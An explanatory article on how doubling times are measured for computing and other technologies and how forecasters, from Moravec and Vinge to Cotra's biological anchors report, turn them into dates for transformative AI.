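# Technological doubling times and the dating of a major transition

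## What is a doubling time, and how is it turned into a date?

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Babylonian clay tablets from about four thousand years ago include an exercise in calculating how long a loan takes to double at a given interest rate. Demographers use doubling times for populations, and biologists use them for cells. The best-known example in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

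Forecasters extend technological trends that have run for decades to estimate when future events will happen, such as the arrival of computers that match the human brain. One such argument starts from technologies that double every two to ten years and ends with a major transition in roughly a century. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers to put into it.

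### Growth rates and doubling times

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its original size. The doubling time d is the value of t at which that factor equals 2, so

d = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 7.2% a year gives a doubling time of ten years, and growth of 41% a year gives two years. Since the percentage stays the same, so does the doubling time: going from one million to two million takes exactly as long as going from one to two.

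A common shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. It works well for slow growth but underestimates the doubling time when growth is fast. At 41% a year it gives 1.7 years, while the correct figure is about two. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put the doubling time for the difficulty of tasks that AI models can complete at about seven months, which means growth of more than 200% a year. At that rate, the shortcut would give about four months.

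Two measurements are enough to calculate a doubling time. If the quantity was q1 in year t1 and q2 in year t2, then d = (t2 − t1) × ln 2 / ln(q2 / q1). For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that personal computers provided 10 MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1993 and just over 100 in 1997. A tenfold rise in four years gives a doubling time of about 14 months. But any two points on a rising curve yield a doubling time, whether or not the growth between them was exponential, so a forecaster needs some way to check whether it was.

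The usual check is to plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 then takes up as much height as the step from 512 to 1,024. Taking the base-2 logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity Q gives

log2 Q(t) = log2 Q(0) + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line that rises by one unit every d years. If the plotted points bend upward, the doubling time is shrinking, and if they flatten out, it is lengthening. Moravec's chart of the computing power that $1,000 bought between 1900 and 1997 bends upward, and in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the accompanying text describes the growth as faster than exponential.

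A straight line also makes extrapolation look more modest than it is, because extending it by a few centimetres can mean a further thousandfold increase. On an ordinary scale, the same trend looks almost flat for most of its history and then rises steeply, because each doubling, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, adds as much as all the growth before it. A quantity that starts at 1 gains 511 units over its first nine doublings and another 512 in the tenth.

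In *The Socio-technological Singularity* (Principia Cybernetica Web), the cybernetician Francis Heylighen attributes growth by a constant percentage to a stable mechanism in which a given number of existing items always produces the same number of new ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as dA/dt = kA, meaning that a quantity A increases at a rate proportional to A itself. The doubling time is then ln 2 / k.

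Small changes to the exponential equation, dA/dt = kA, produce the two other curves that matter most in this kind of forecasting. Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kA^r with r greater than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The subtracted term is negligible at first but later makes the curve level off at a ceiling K. The simplest dating method uses neither curve and assumes that the doubling time d stays constant.

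### The dating formula

To get a date, a forecaster picks a threshold, meaning the level of the measured quantity at which the transition is supposed to happen. After n doublings the quantity stands at 2^n times its present level, so it reaches the threshold when 2^n equals the threshold divided by the present level. That value of n is the gap, counted in doublings. Each doubling takes d years, and the waiting time T is therefore

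T = d × log2(threshold / present level)

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that help to improve AI, uses a more general version that works for any growth curve. It defines the first-crossing time of a threshold y as the earliest time at which capability x(t) reaches y, or T(y) = inf{t ≥ 0 : x(t) ≥ y}. This separates where the threshold is from how fast capability approaches it. The model sets present capability at 0 and the frontier of the current research paradigm at 1. In its reference case, capability reaches the first threshold at time 1/r and the second at 4/r, where r is a reference rate. The second therefore takes four times as long to reach as the first, but giving either a calendar date requires a value for r.

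The formula's three numerical inputs are the present level, the threshold and the doubling time. A forecast of a transition needs a fourth input, the claim that crossing the threshold brings about the transition. Moravec's forecast for human-like machines shows where each input comes from.

Moravec chose the 100 MIPS of a 1997 personal computer as the present level. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, which was within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate for the brain, or fewer than seven doublings away. Moravec set them aside because nobody, he argued, would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so the date that mattered was when a sufficient "brain" would cost about $1,000. Starting from a personal computer instead of a supercomputer roughly tripled the number of doublings needed.

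Moravec based the threshold on the retina, which performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec cited chess as support, because the Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of the estimate. That result fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec thought this plausible, but nobody had measured it, so the chess result is weak confirmation.

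Estimates of the threshold vary widely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a 1992 workshop on machine thought at which a minority believed the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed, which could make the shortfall as much as ten orders of magnitude. Closing the gap would take at most about 10 doublings on the first view and up to about 33 on the second.

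By Moravec's numbers, the gap was a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months. Starting from 1997, 20 doublings would take until about 2017 at 12 months each, or until 2027 at 18 months each. Moravec's published estimate was the 2020s.

That date is for hardware. To extend it to intelligent machines, Moravec argued that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers' computers do. His evidence was a series of vision tasks: 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. This is reasonable evidence for those tasks, but they fall well short of human-level thought. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also relied largely on the hardware trend and expected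 superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but he was less sure that it would arrive at the same time as the hardware. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts. In that case, self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, a delay the dating formula does not include.

A quantity can also pass a threshold without anyone noticing. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, estimate that the world's general-purpose computers together performed well over 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that a single human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^17 synaptic operations per second. By that comparison computers had already overtaken a brain, but nobody lists 2007 as a great transition. The comparison was between all the world's computers and one brain, and nobody had given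 a good reason to expect this crossing to change much.

### What fits into a century

A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 50 times in a century, which multiplies it by 2^50, or about 10^15. If it doubles every ten years instead, it doubles only 10 times and grows by a factor of 1,024. Growth over a century therefore differs by a factor of about a trillion between the two ends of the two-to-ten-year range.

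A doubling time alone therefore does not give a date. If a technology doubles every two years and is expected to bring a transition in about a century, the implied threshold is about 10^15 times the present level. With a doubling time of ten years, the same century implies a threshold only about a thousand times the present level. The table gives rounded waiting times for several gaps between the present level and the threshold.

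| Threshold divided by present level | Gap in doublings | Wait at 2 years per doubling | Wait at 5 years per doubling | Wait at 10 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 40 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 60 years | 150 years | 300 years |
| 10^15 | 50 | 100 years | 250 years | 500 years |

Three different gaps all give a result of a hundred years, so an estimate of "about a century" needs separate evidence about the size of the gap. Gillings and colleagues offer this kind of evidence by comparing the world's digital data with the information in all DNA.

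### What forecasters mean by a transition

Judging the fourth input requires knowing what is supposed to happen at the threshold, and forecasters have borrowed the idea of a transition from several places.

Valentin Turchin's 1977 concept of a "metasystem transition" comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Principia Cybernetica summarises it as the emergence of a new level of control that integrates a set of subsystems below it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin co-wrote, gives the joining of cells into multicellular organisms as the classic case and the formation of an army from conscripts as another.

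The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995 that life became more complex through a series of "major transitions" in how organisms store and transmit information. In many of them, units that had replicated independently became parts of a larger unit. The revised list in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) runs from the first protocells to human societies with language.

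Vinge uses "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which existing models of the future are no longer useful. The mathematical meaning of "singularity" is narrower: a point at which a formula gives infinity. Ord remarks that futurists have applied the word to various pivotal moments.

Turchin's definition is based on control, the biologists' on inheritance and reproduction, and Vinge's on intelligence. None of them refers to an amount. Digital storage could grow by a factor of 10^15 without a new level of control appearing, and a new level could presumably appear after a much smaller increase. Inferring a transition from growth in a quantity therefore always requires a separate argument.

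Biologists disagree about which transitions belong on the biological list, though it may look like the firmest precedent because its transitions have actually happened. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that the original eight transitions had no theoretical unity. The step from primate societies to human societies with language, for example, did not merge free-living creatures into a higher-level individual. This is a problem for Gillings and colleagues, who present digital information as the successor to RNA, DNA and human culture, because culture is their nearest precedent. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* sets a stricter standard: the original units can replicate only as part of the new whole, and natural selection acts on the whole. A large, fast-growing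 volume of data would not meet that standard.

A transition in biology also does not imply that the old system disappears. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler and more complex levels of organisation coexist, and Szathmáry acknowledges that one can still regard the Earth as dominated by prokaryotes, the simple cells that include bacteria. A forecast that digital systems will take over a leading role from genes or people is a stronger claim than the biological term supports.

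Even a correct crossing date might mark only one point in a long transition. *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (Last, 2015) describes each transition as an S-curve between two levels of organisation, and estimates that the move to agriculture took thousands of years and the move to industry took centuries. Last thinks another human transition could come this century, but bases this on the internet and new energy sources rather than on a doubling time.

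Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn also expect a new metasystem transition, in the form of a "global brain". In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Future of Humanity*, they complain that most studies of the future naively extend existing trends without any underlying theory. Their own theory predicts the kind of change but not its date, whereas a growth curve can supply a date for almost any chosen threshold. In his Principia Cybernetica Web essay on the singularity, Heylighen warns that extrapolating such a curve can give one date, a different date, or none, depending on which variable the forecaster considers most important and which years the data cover.

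## How are doubling times measured, and how fast has computing grown?

Heylighen's warning about variables and years applies to measuring past growth as much as to extrapolating it. Published doubling times for computing range from under a year to more than twenty years. Most of these figures do not contradict each other. They differ because every estimate requires several choices, each of which can change the result.

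### From raw data to a doubling time

For example, Epoch AI, a research institute, recently estimated how much more computing a dollar spent on AI chips buys each year, in *Chip performance per dollar*. It measured performance as the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It collected sales and prices for 24 chips sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of all the chips sold by what buyers had paid, adjusted to late-2025 dollars with the consumer price index.

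That left twelve quarterly figures. The last step is to take their logarithms and fit a straight line:

log2 Q_i = a + b × t_i + e_i

Here Q_i is the performance per dollar in quarter i, t_i is the date in years, and e_i is the vertical distance between the point and the line. The usual method, least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared distances. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b. Epoch AI found growth of 49% a year, or about 0.58 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. To estimate the uncertainty, it refitted the line to random resamples of the data and got a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

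Many researchers use other logarithms. With natural logarithms the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope, and with base-10 logarithms it is 0.301 divided by the slope. Confusing them causes large errors. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 19.5% a year between 2000 and 2005, but this is a base-10 logarithmic rate. The cost fell by about 36% a year and halved every year and a half, so performance per dollar doubled in that time. A reader who took 19.5% for an ordinary percentage would calculate a halving time of more than three years.

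Correcting for inflation makes little difference over short periods. Without the correction, Epoch AI's growth rate falls from 49% to 45% a year and the doubling time rises to 1.9 years. Over longer periods, it matters whether researchers adjust for prices or wages. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the cost of calculation from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. The cost fell by a factor of 7 trillion relative to general prices and 73 trillion relative to wages, because wages rose much faster than prices. These declines equal about 43 and 46 halvings, so the choice hardly affects the doubling time, but it changes a comparison of the first and last cost levels by a factor of ten.

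### What counts as performance

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. Until the early 2000s, adding components also made chips faster, because smaller circuits could run at higher clock rates. Then heat stopped clock rates from rising, and manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster.

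A faster chip does little to speed up a computer if memory can't supply data quickly enough. Each new generation of chips also needs a larger market than the last, because the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years. For a long time, whole computers kept pace with chips. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that between 1946 and 2009, both the speed of computers and the calculations they performed per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years.

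Coyle and Hampton found that the costs of speed and throughput changed at different rates. They used SPEC, a family of industry tests that measures both how quickly a machine finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. For integer arithmetic between 2000 and 2005, the cost of throughput halved every 1.2 years and the cost of single-task speed every 2.7 years. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of throughput took about six years to halve, while the cost of single-task speed in floating-point arithmetic, the kind used for scientific work, rose at a rate that would double it in about five years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that pandemic shortages and demand from AI may have contributed. SPEC mostly covers high-end servers, so these figures may not hold for phones or home computers.

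Even tests meant to measure the same thing can disagree. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks for office computers on the same 30 machines over eleven months. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.8 years on one and every 2.9 years on the other, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the discrepancy. Over longer periods, the doubling time also depends on which operation is counted. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, a doubling time of 1.5 years, while floating-point operations per second per dollar have taken 7.7 years to grow tenfold, a doubling time of 2.3 years.

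No single test covers two centuries, so Nordhaus had to join several. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Early machines could only add, so he rated them on addition time. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that included memory and word size, and for later ones he used benchmarks. Errors could build up at every join, so a colleague checked the index by timing a modern Dell computer on plain addition and multiplication. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test and 410 billion times as fast by the index. These results are close for an index that covers so many kinds of machine, though the check tested only arithmetic.

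Official statistics show much slower progress. The US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to general prices between 1969 and 2004, or by half every three years. Nordhaus found halving times of 1.2 to 1.4 years, depending on the subperiod. He measured what the machines could do, whereas conventional price studies mostly infer quality from their components.

Researchers can also measure the total capacity of many devices instead of the capacity of one. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated the combined capacity of the world's devices from 1986 to 2007. Its inventory covered 60 kinds of technology, including paper, vinyl records and X-ray film. General-purpose computing grew by 58% a year (doubling every 1.5 years), two-way telecommunication by 28% (2.8 years), storage by 23% (3.3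 years) and broadcasting by 6% (12 years). *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) updated the growth rates to 25% for storage and 7% for broadcasting, which shortens the doubling time for broadcasting to about ten years.

These totals don't measure technical progress alone, because they also grow when people buy more devices, even if no device improves. They include gains from better compression, which by 2007 let the same telecommunication hardware carry about three times as much information as in 1986 and accounts for roughly a fifth of the doublings in that category. Hilbert and López also measured capacity, not unique content, so a thousand copies of the same film count a thousand times.

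The same distinction explains the short doubling times for AI hardware in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and the computation used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Performance per dollar doubles more slowly, every 1.7 years. From early 2024 to late 2025, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price study grew about 2.7-fold, and performance per dollar about 2.5-fold. So roughly half of the growth in new capacity, measured in doublings, came from buyers spending more.

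### The best device or the typical one

Some researchers track only devices that beat everything before them, while others average over everything on sale. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* did both for 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time for performance per dollar was 2.5 years across all of them, almost three years for the best-value GPU of each month, and 2.1 years for the GPUs that AI researchers used. Epoch AI suspected that the last figure partly reflected laboratories moving to better GPUs over time, and so overstated the improvement in the hardware.

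The newer chip data contain an even sharper contrast. Google's TPU v6e offered the most performance per dollar of any chip in the set when it went on sale in 2024, and no later chip had beaten it by the end of 2025. A record series for those six quarters would therefore be flat. Average performance per dollar more than doubled in the same period, as buyers moved from older Nvidia chips to newer ones. (Google's figure benefits from a cost price that leaves out the profit margin Nvidia's customers pay, so the size of its lead is doubtful.)

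A record series suits a transition that needs just one sufficiently powerful machine, while an average is a better guide if the transition needs millions of affordable ones. Records are also biased, because they can stay flat but can't get worse. A record series therefore could not have shown the rise in floating-point costs that Coyle and Hampton found.

The average cost of computing depends on how much weight each type of processor gets. Coyle and Hampton combined the costs of ordinary processors and GPUs for 2015 to 2022 without knowing how much of the world's computing each performed. When they assumed that GPUs reached 5% of use by the end of the period, the combined cost took about 16 years to halve. When they assumed 50%, it took 3.6 years. The paper's figures could therefore be used to argue either that progress in computing has nearly stopped or that it has only slowed.

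### Years and chance

Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell at very different rates in different periods. Before 1945 it fell so slowly that the decline was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It then halved about every 1.5 years until the mid-1950s, every 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, and every 11 months in the following decade. In his tests, a break in the trend at 1944 fitted best, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

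Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, fitted one exponential to the record for calculations per second from 1890 to 2004 and found growth of 37% a year, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. The exponential fits well, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on the usual statistic. But if Nordhaus is right about 1944, the 2.2-year figure averages half a century of very little progress with sixty years of very fast progress and doesn't describe either period.

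The GPU figures have the same weakness. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 years comes from a single trend line fitted to data from 2006 to 2021. Coyle and Hampton used performance and price data from the same 470 GPUs but let the slope change in 2015. They found a halving time of 2.1 years before 2015 and 3.7 years after. For the newer AI chips, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which would mean a doubling time of twelve years. It then roughly doubled in a year with the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data contain about one such jump, so the estimate of 1.7 years could easily change when the next generation arrives.

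Chance variation is a further problem because the simplest confidence intervals for a fitted line assume that the errors are independent, so that knowing one point is above the line doesn't help you predict the next. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites work by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond that describes technological progress as a random walk around an exponential trend. In a random walk, each year's growth is the long-run average plus a random amount, and a slow year doesn't make later years any faster. Errors then carry over from one year to the next.

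Suppose a technology doubles every two years on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the errors are independent scatter around a line, 25 years of data give a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.1 years for the doubling time. If they are shocks to each year's growth, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.5/√25, or 0.1 doublings a year, and the interval widens to 1.4 to 3.3 years. Treating such shocks as independent scatter makes the interval too narrow, often by a lot.

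If the series follows a random walk, the best estimate of its average growth rate is total growth divided by time, which depends only on the first and last observations. Epoch AI's series rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar in two and three-quarter years. Those two points give a doubling time of 2.1 years, compared with 1.7 years from the fitted line.

### Measured doubling times

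The table converts growth rates into doubling times where the source gives only a rate. For costs it shows the time taken to halve.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Cost of computing | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
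| Cost of computing | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| World general-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 1.5 years | Hilbert and López |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| GPU performance per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Cost of computing, ordinary processors | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Cost of computing, ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
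| Cost of computing, ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| World two-way telecommunication | 1986–2007 | 2.8 years | Hilbert and López |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 3.0 years | Koh and Magee |
| World information storage | 1986–2007 | 3.3 years | Hilbert and López |
| Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 4.0 years | Koh and Magee |
| Electric power transmitted × distance | 1889–2005 | 5.6 years | Koh and Magee |
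| Engine and motor power per dollar | 1896–2002 | 11 years | Koh and Magee |
| World broadcasting | 1986–2007 | 12 years | Hilbert and López |
| Energy stored per dollar (batteries) | 1950–2005 | 23 years | Koh and Magee |
| Energy stored per kilogram (batteries) | 1884–2005 | 25 years | Koh and Magee |

The 21-year doubling time for ordinary processors is an average over four SPEC measures, one of which was getting worse. Its 95% interval runs from about 12 years to more than 90, so it is better evidence of a severe slowdown than of any particular rate. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured the speed of AI chips regardless of price.

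### Slow technologies and the choice of examples

Storage, telecommunication, bandwidth and electricity transmission all have doubling times of two to ten years, as did GPU performance per dollar up to 2021. The cost of computing has halved faster than every two years in most decades since the Second World War, and so has the cost of a given amount of AI chip performance since 2023. Broadcasting has a doubling time slightly under or over ten years, depending on which of Hilbert and López's figures one uses.

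Batteries and engines are clearly outside it, and so are some activities close to computing itself. By a common rule of thumb, improvements in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, double the speed of software only about every 18 years. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 15 years. In drug discovery, the number of new drugs companies got per dollar of research spending fell for decades, so that trend has a halving time rather than a doubling time.

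Koh and Magee made the most systematic comparison between fast and slow fields. They measured storage, transport and transformation for both information and energy, using records from a century or more where they could find them. Information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year, and energy technologies by 3% to 13%. Koh and Magee attribute the gap to physics and design. Converting energy always wastes some of it, while a system can pass on information without loss. Information systems also divide more easily into parts that engineers can improve separately. Koh and Magee reject the explanation that energy technologies are older and have used up their easy improvements, because most of the energy measures grew at a steady percentage for over a hundred years.

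Engine power per dollar was the exception to steady growth, and hardly improved in the last 60 years of the data. Manufacturers may have focused instead on fuel efficiency, noise and emissions, which the measure doesn't include. Any technology can look stagnant if its makers stop trying to improve what researchers measure.

Collections of trends probably over-represent fast-improving technologies. Koh and Magee had more trouble finding data on energy than on information, and they suggest that people track slow-changing things less carefully. Magee, Basnet and colleagues later found good exponential fits for all 28 technologies they examined in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014). This is strong evidence that steady percentage growth is common, but the comparison included only technologies with a long record of performance data, and many technologies have no such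 record.

Singh and colleagues tried to get around this. Direct measurements existed for only about 30 groups of technologies, covering less than 15% of US patents, so they sorted almost the whole patent system into 1,757 groups and estimated each group's rate of improvement from how central its patents were in the citation network. Earlier work had tested this method on the measured technologies. The estimates run from 1.9% a year (a doubling time of about 37 years) for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% a year (a few months) for one kind of network software. Nobody has checked most of these estimates against actual performance. They do suggest that the bias runs in both directions, because the fastest groups were mostly software, which Singh and colleagues list among the fields where long performance records hardly exist.

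Another drawback of picking the fastest-growing technology is that it may be starting from far behind. In Koh and Magee's data, the energy capacitors store per litre grew by 21.5% a year, compared with 3.7% for batteries, but the best capacitors still held only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. If both rates had continued, capacitors would have needed almost thirty years to catch up.

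## How are several doubling times combined?

Capacitors and batteries compete, so a forecaster can ask which will be ahead and when. More often, technologies work together. The models an AI company can train depend on chip prices, the efficiency of its algorithms and its budget, each of which has its own doubling time. How to combine these doubling times depends on whether the quantities multiply, add up or limit one another.

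### Products, totals and bottlenecks

Suppose one quantity doubles every two years and another every ten. If the result is their product, their growth rates add. The first contributes half a doubling a year and the second a tenth, so the product doubles 0.6 times a year, or once every 1.7 years. In general,

1/D = 1/d1 + 1/d2 + ...

where D is the combined doubling time. The rule follows from the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. D is always shorter than the shortest doubling time in the list, because even a slow factor helps a little as long as it is growing.

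The growth rate of a ratio is the numerator's growth rate minus the denominator's. In Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as many operations per second. Performance therefore doubled about 7.6 times and price about 2.5 times, so performance per dollar doubled just over five times.

When quantities are added, by contrast, the doubling time of the total can change even if those of its parts don't. Suppose one quantity doubles every ten years, another doubles every two, and the slow one starts out 1,000 times larger. At first their total doubles about every ten years. After 25 years the two are equal, and the total is doubling every 3.3 years. After 50 years the fast one is 1,000 times larger, and the total doubles about every two years. On a logarithmic scale, the total bends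 upward. This can happen in a series like Hilbert and López's storage total, which counts paper and vinyl along with hard disks.

Other results require several inputs in fixed proportions, as a car requires an engine and four wheels. Output then depends on whichever input is scarcest. If one input doubles every two years and another every ten, and the slower one starts with a 32-fold surplus, output doubles every two years until the surplus runs out after 12.5 years, and every ten years after that. Data from the first 12 years would show no sign of the slowdown. Such a result can be dated by finding when each input reaches its required level and taking the latest date.

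The table applies each rule to the same two quantities, starting from equal levels, and adds two kinds of average.

| Method | Growth in a century | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two | 10^18 | 50 years |
| Sum of the two | 6 × 10^14 | 62 years |
| Average growth rate (doubling every 3.3 years) | 10^9 | 100 years |
| Average doubling time (6 years) | 10^5 | 180 years |
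| Scarcer of the two | 1,000 | 300 years |

Averaging the doubling times is the hardest method to justify, though it is the most tempting. The six-year average matches none of the three rules. Averaging also gives slow technologies too much weight, because a technology that hardly improves has an enormous doubling time. Adding a third technology that doubles every 100 years would raise the average from 6 to 37 years, even though the other two would be improving as fast as before. The average growth rate is a more sensible description of a typical technology in the group, but it doesn't give the date of anything that depends on the technologies jointly.

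### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast built on the product rule is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to date "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, by estimating when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train it. What a developer can afford depends on how much it will spend, how many arithmetic operations a dollar buys, and how efficiently its algorithms use them. The product of these three factors is often called effective compute.

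The threshold came from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, and has a median of about 10^28 operations. The highest, about 10^41, covers all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Three others assume a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. They differ in how much experience it takes to determine whether a change has improved the network, and their central values are 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37. The last, at about 10^33, takes the number of adjustable parameters from the size of the human genome. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

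For the growth rates, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. With 2.5 years for efficiency, the combined rate is

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year

which gives a doubling time of about nine months, although none of the three factors doubles faster than every two years.

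In simplified form, Cotra's calculation starts with a $1 billion training run, which she expected by 2025. On her price assumptions, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 operations that year, and algorithms would be about four times as efficient as in 2020. Multiplying the three figures gives the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms. The middle neural-network anchor, 3 × 10^34 operations, is about 24 doublings higher. At 1.3 doublings a year, effective compute would reach it around 2044.

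Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040, roughly when the cap starts to matter. After that, spending adds little growth, so the combined doubling time lengthens to 1.2 years and the simplified date moves to about 2045. The full model gave a later median of 2052, partly because it put 40% of its weight on thresholds far above 3 × 10^34. Cotra rounded this median to 2050.

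Fast combined growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, or about 43 doublings. With a doubling time of nine months, effective compute grows by that much in about 32 years, whereas with a doubling time of six years it would take more than 250.

### Revisions and errors

In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough for a transformation, which lowered the threshold. She also raised the starting level. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used as a reference, that large companies paid a third to a half of what she had assumed, and that they used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these made computation nearly ten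 times cheaper than in the original report. A tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, so at her assumed growth rates this correction brought the date forward by only about two and a half years.

Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, spending to double every 8.4 years, and algorithmic efficiency to double every 1.6 years. Although those rates combine to a doubling time of about one year, not much longer than Cotra's nine months, the model's median date moved to around 2090.

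Lower starting levels explain some of the difference. For example, the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. The rest probably comes from the model's cap on algorithmic progress. Once efficiency stops improving, the superforecasters' other two trends produce a doubling only every 2.8 years, compared with 1.1 years for Cotra's before 2040. Two forecasts can therefore have similar combined doubling times and still be decades apart if one depends on a factor that soon stops improving. By 2023, the superforecasters' figures for hardware prices and for the largest training run had already proved too pessimistic. The superforecasters also didn't accept the model. They put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at about 4%, while the model with their inputs gave 35%.

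Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Efficiency grew by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% or so she had assumed. The retrospective argues that her estimate was too low because matching an old image-recognition system was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while frontier AI had plenty. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

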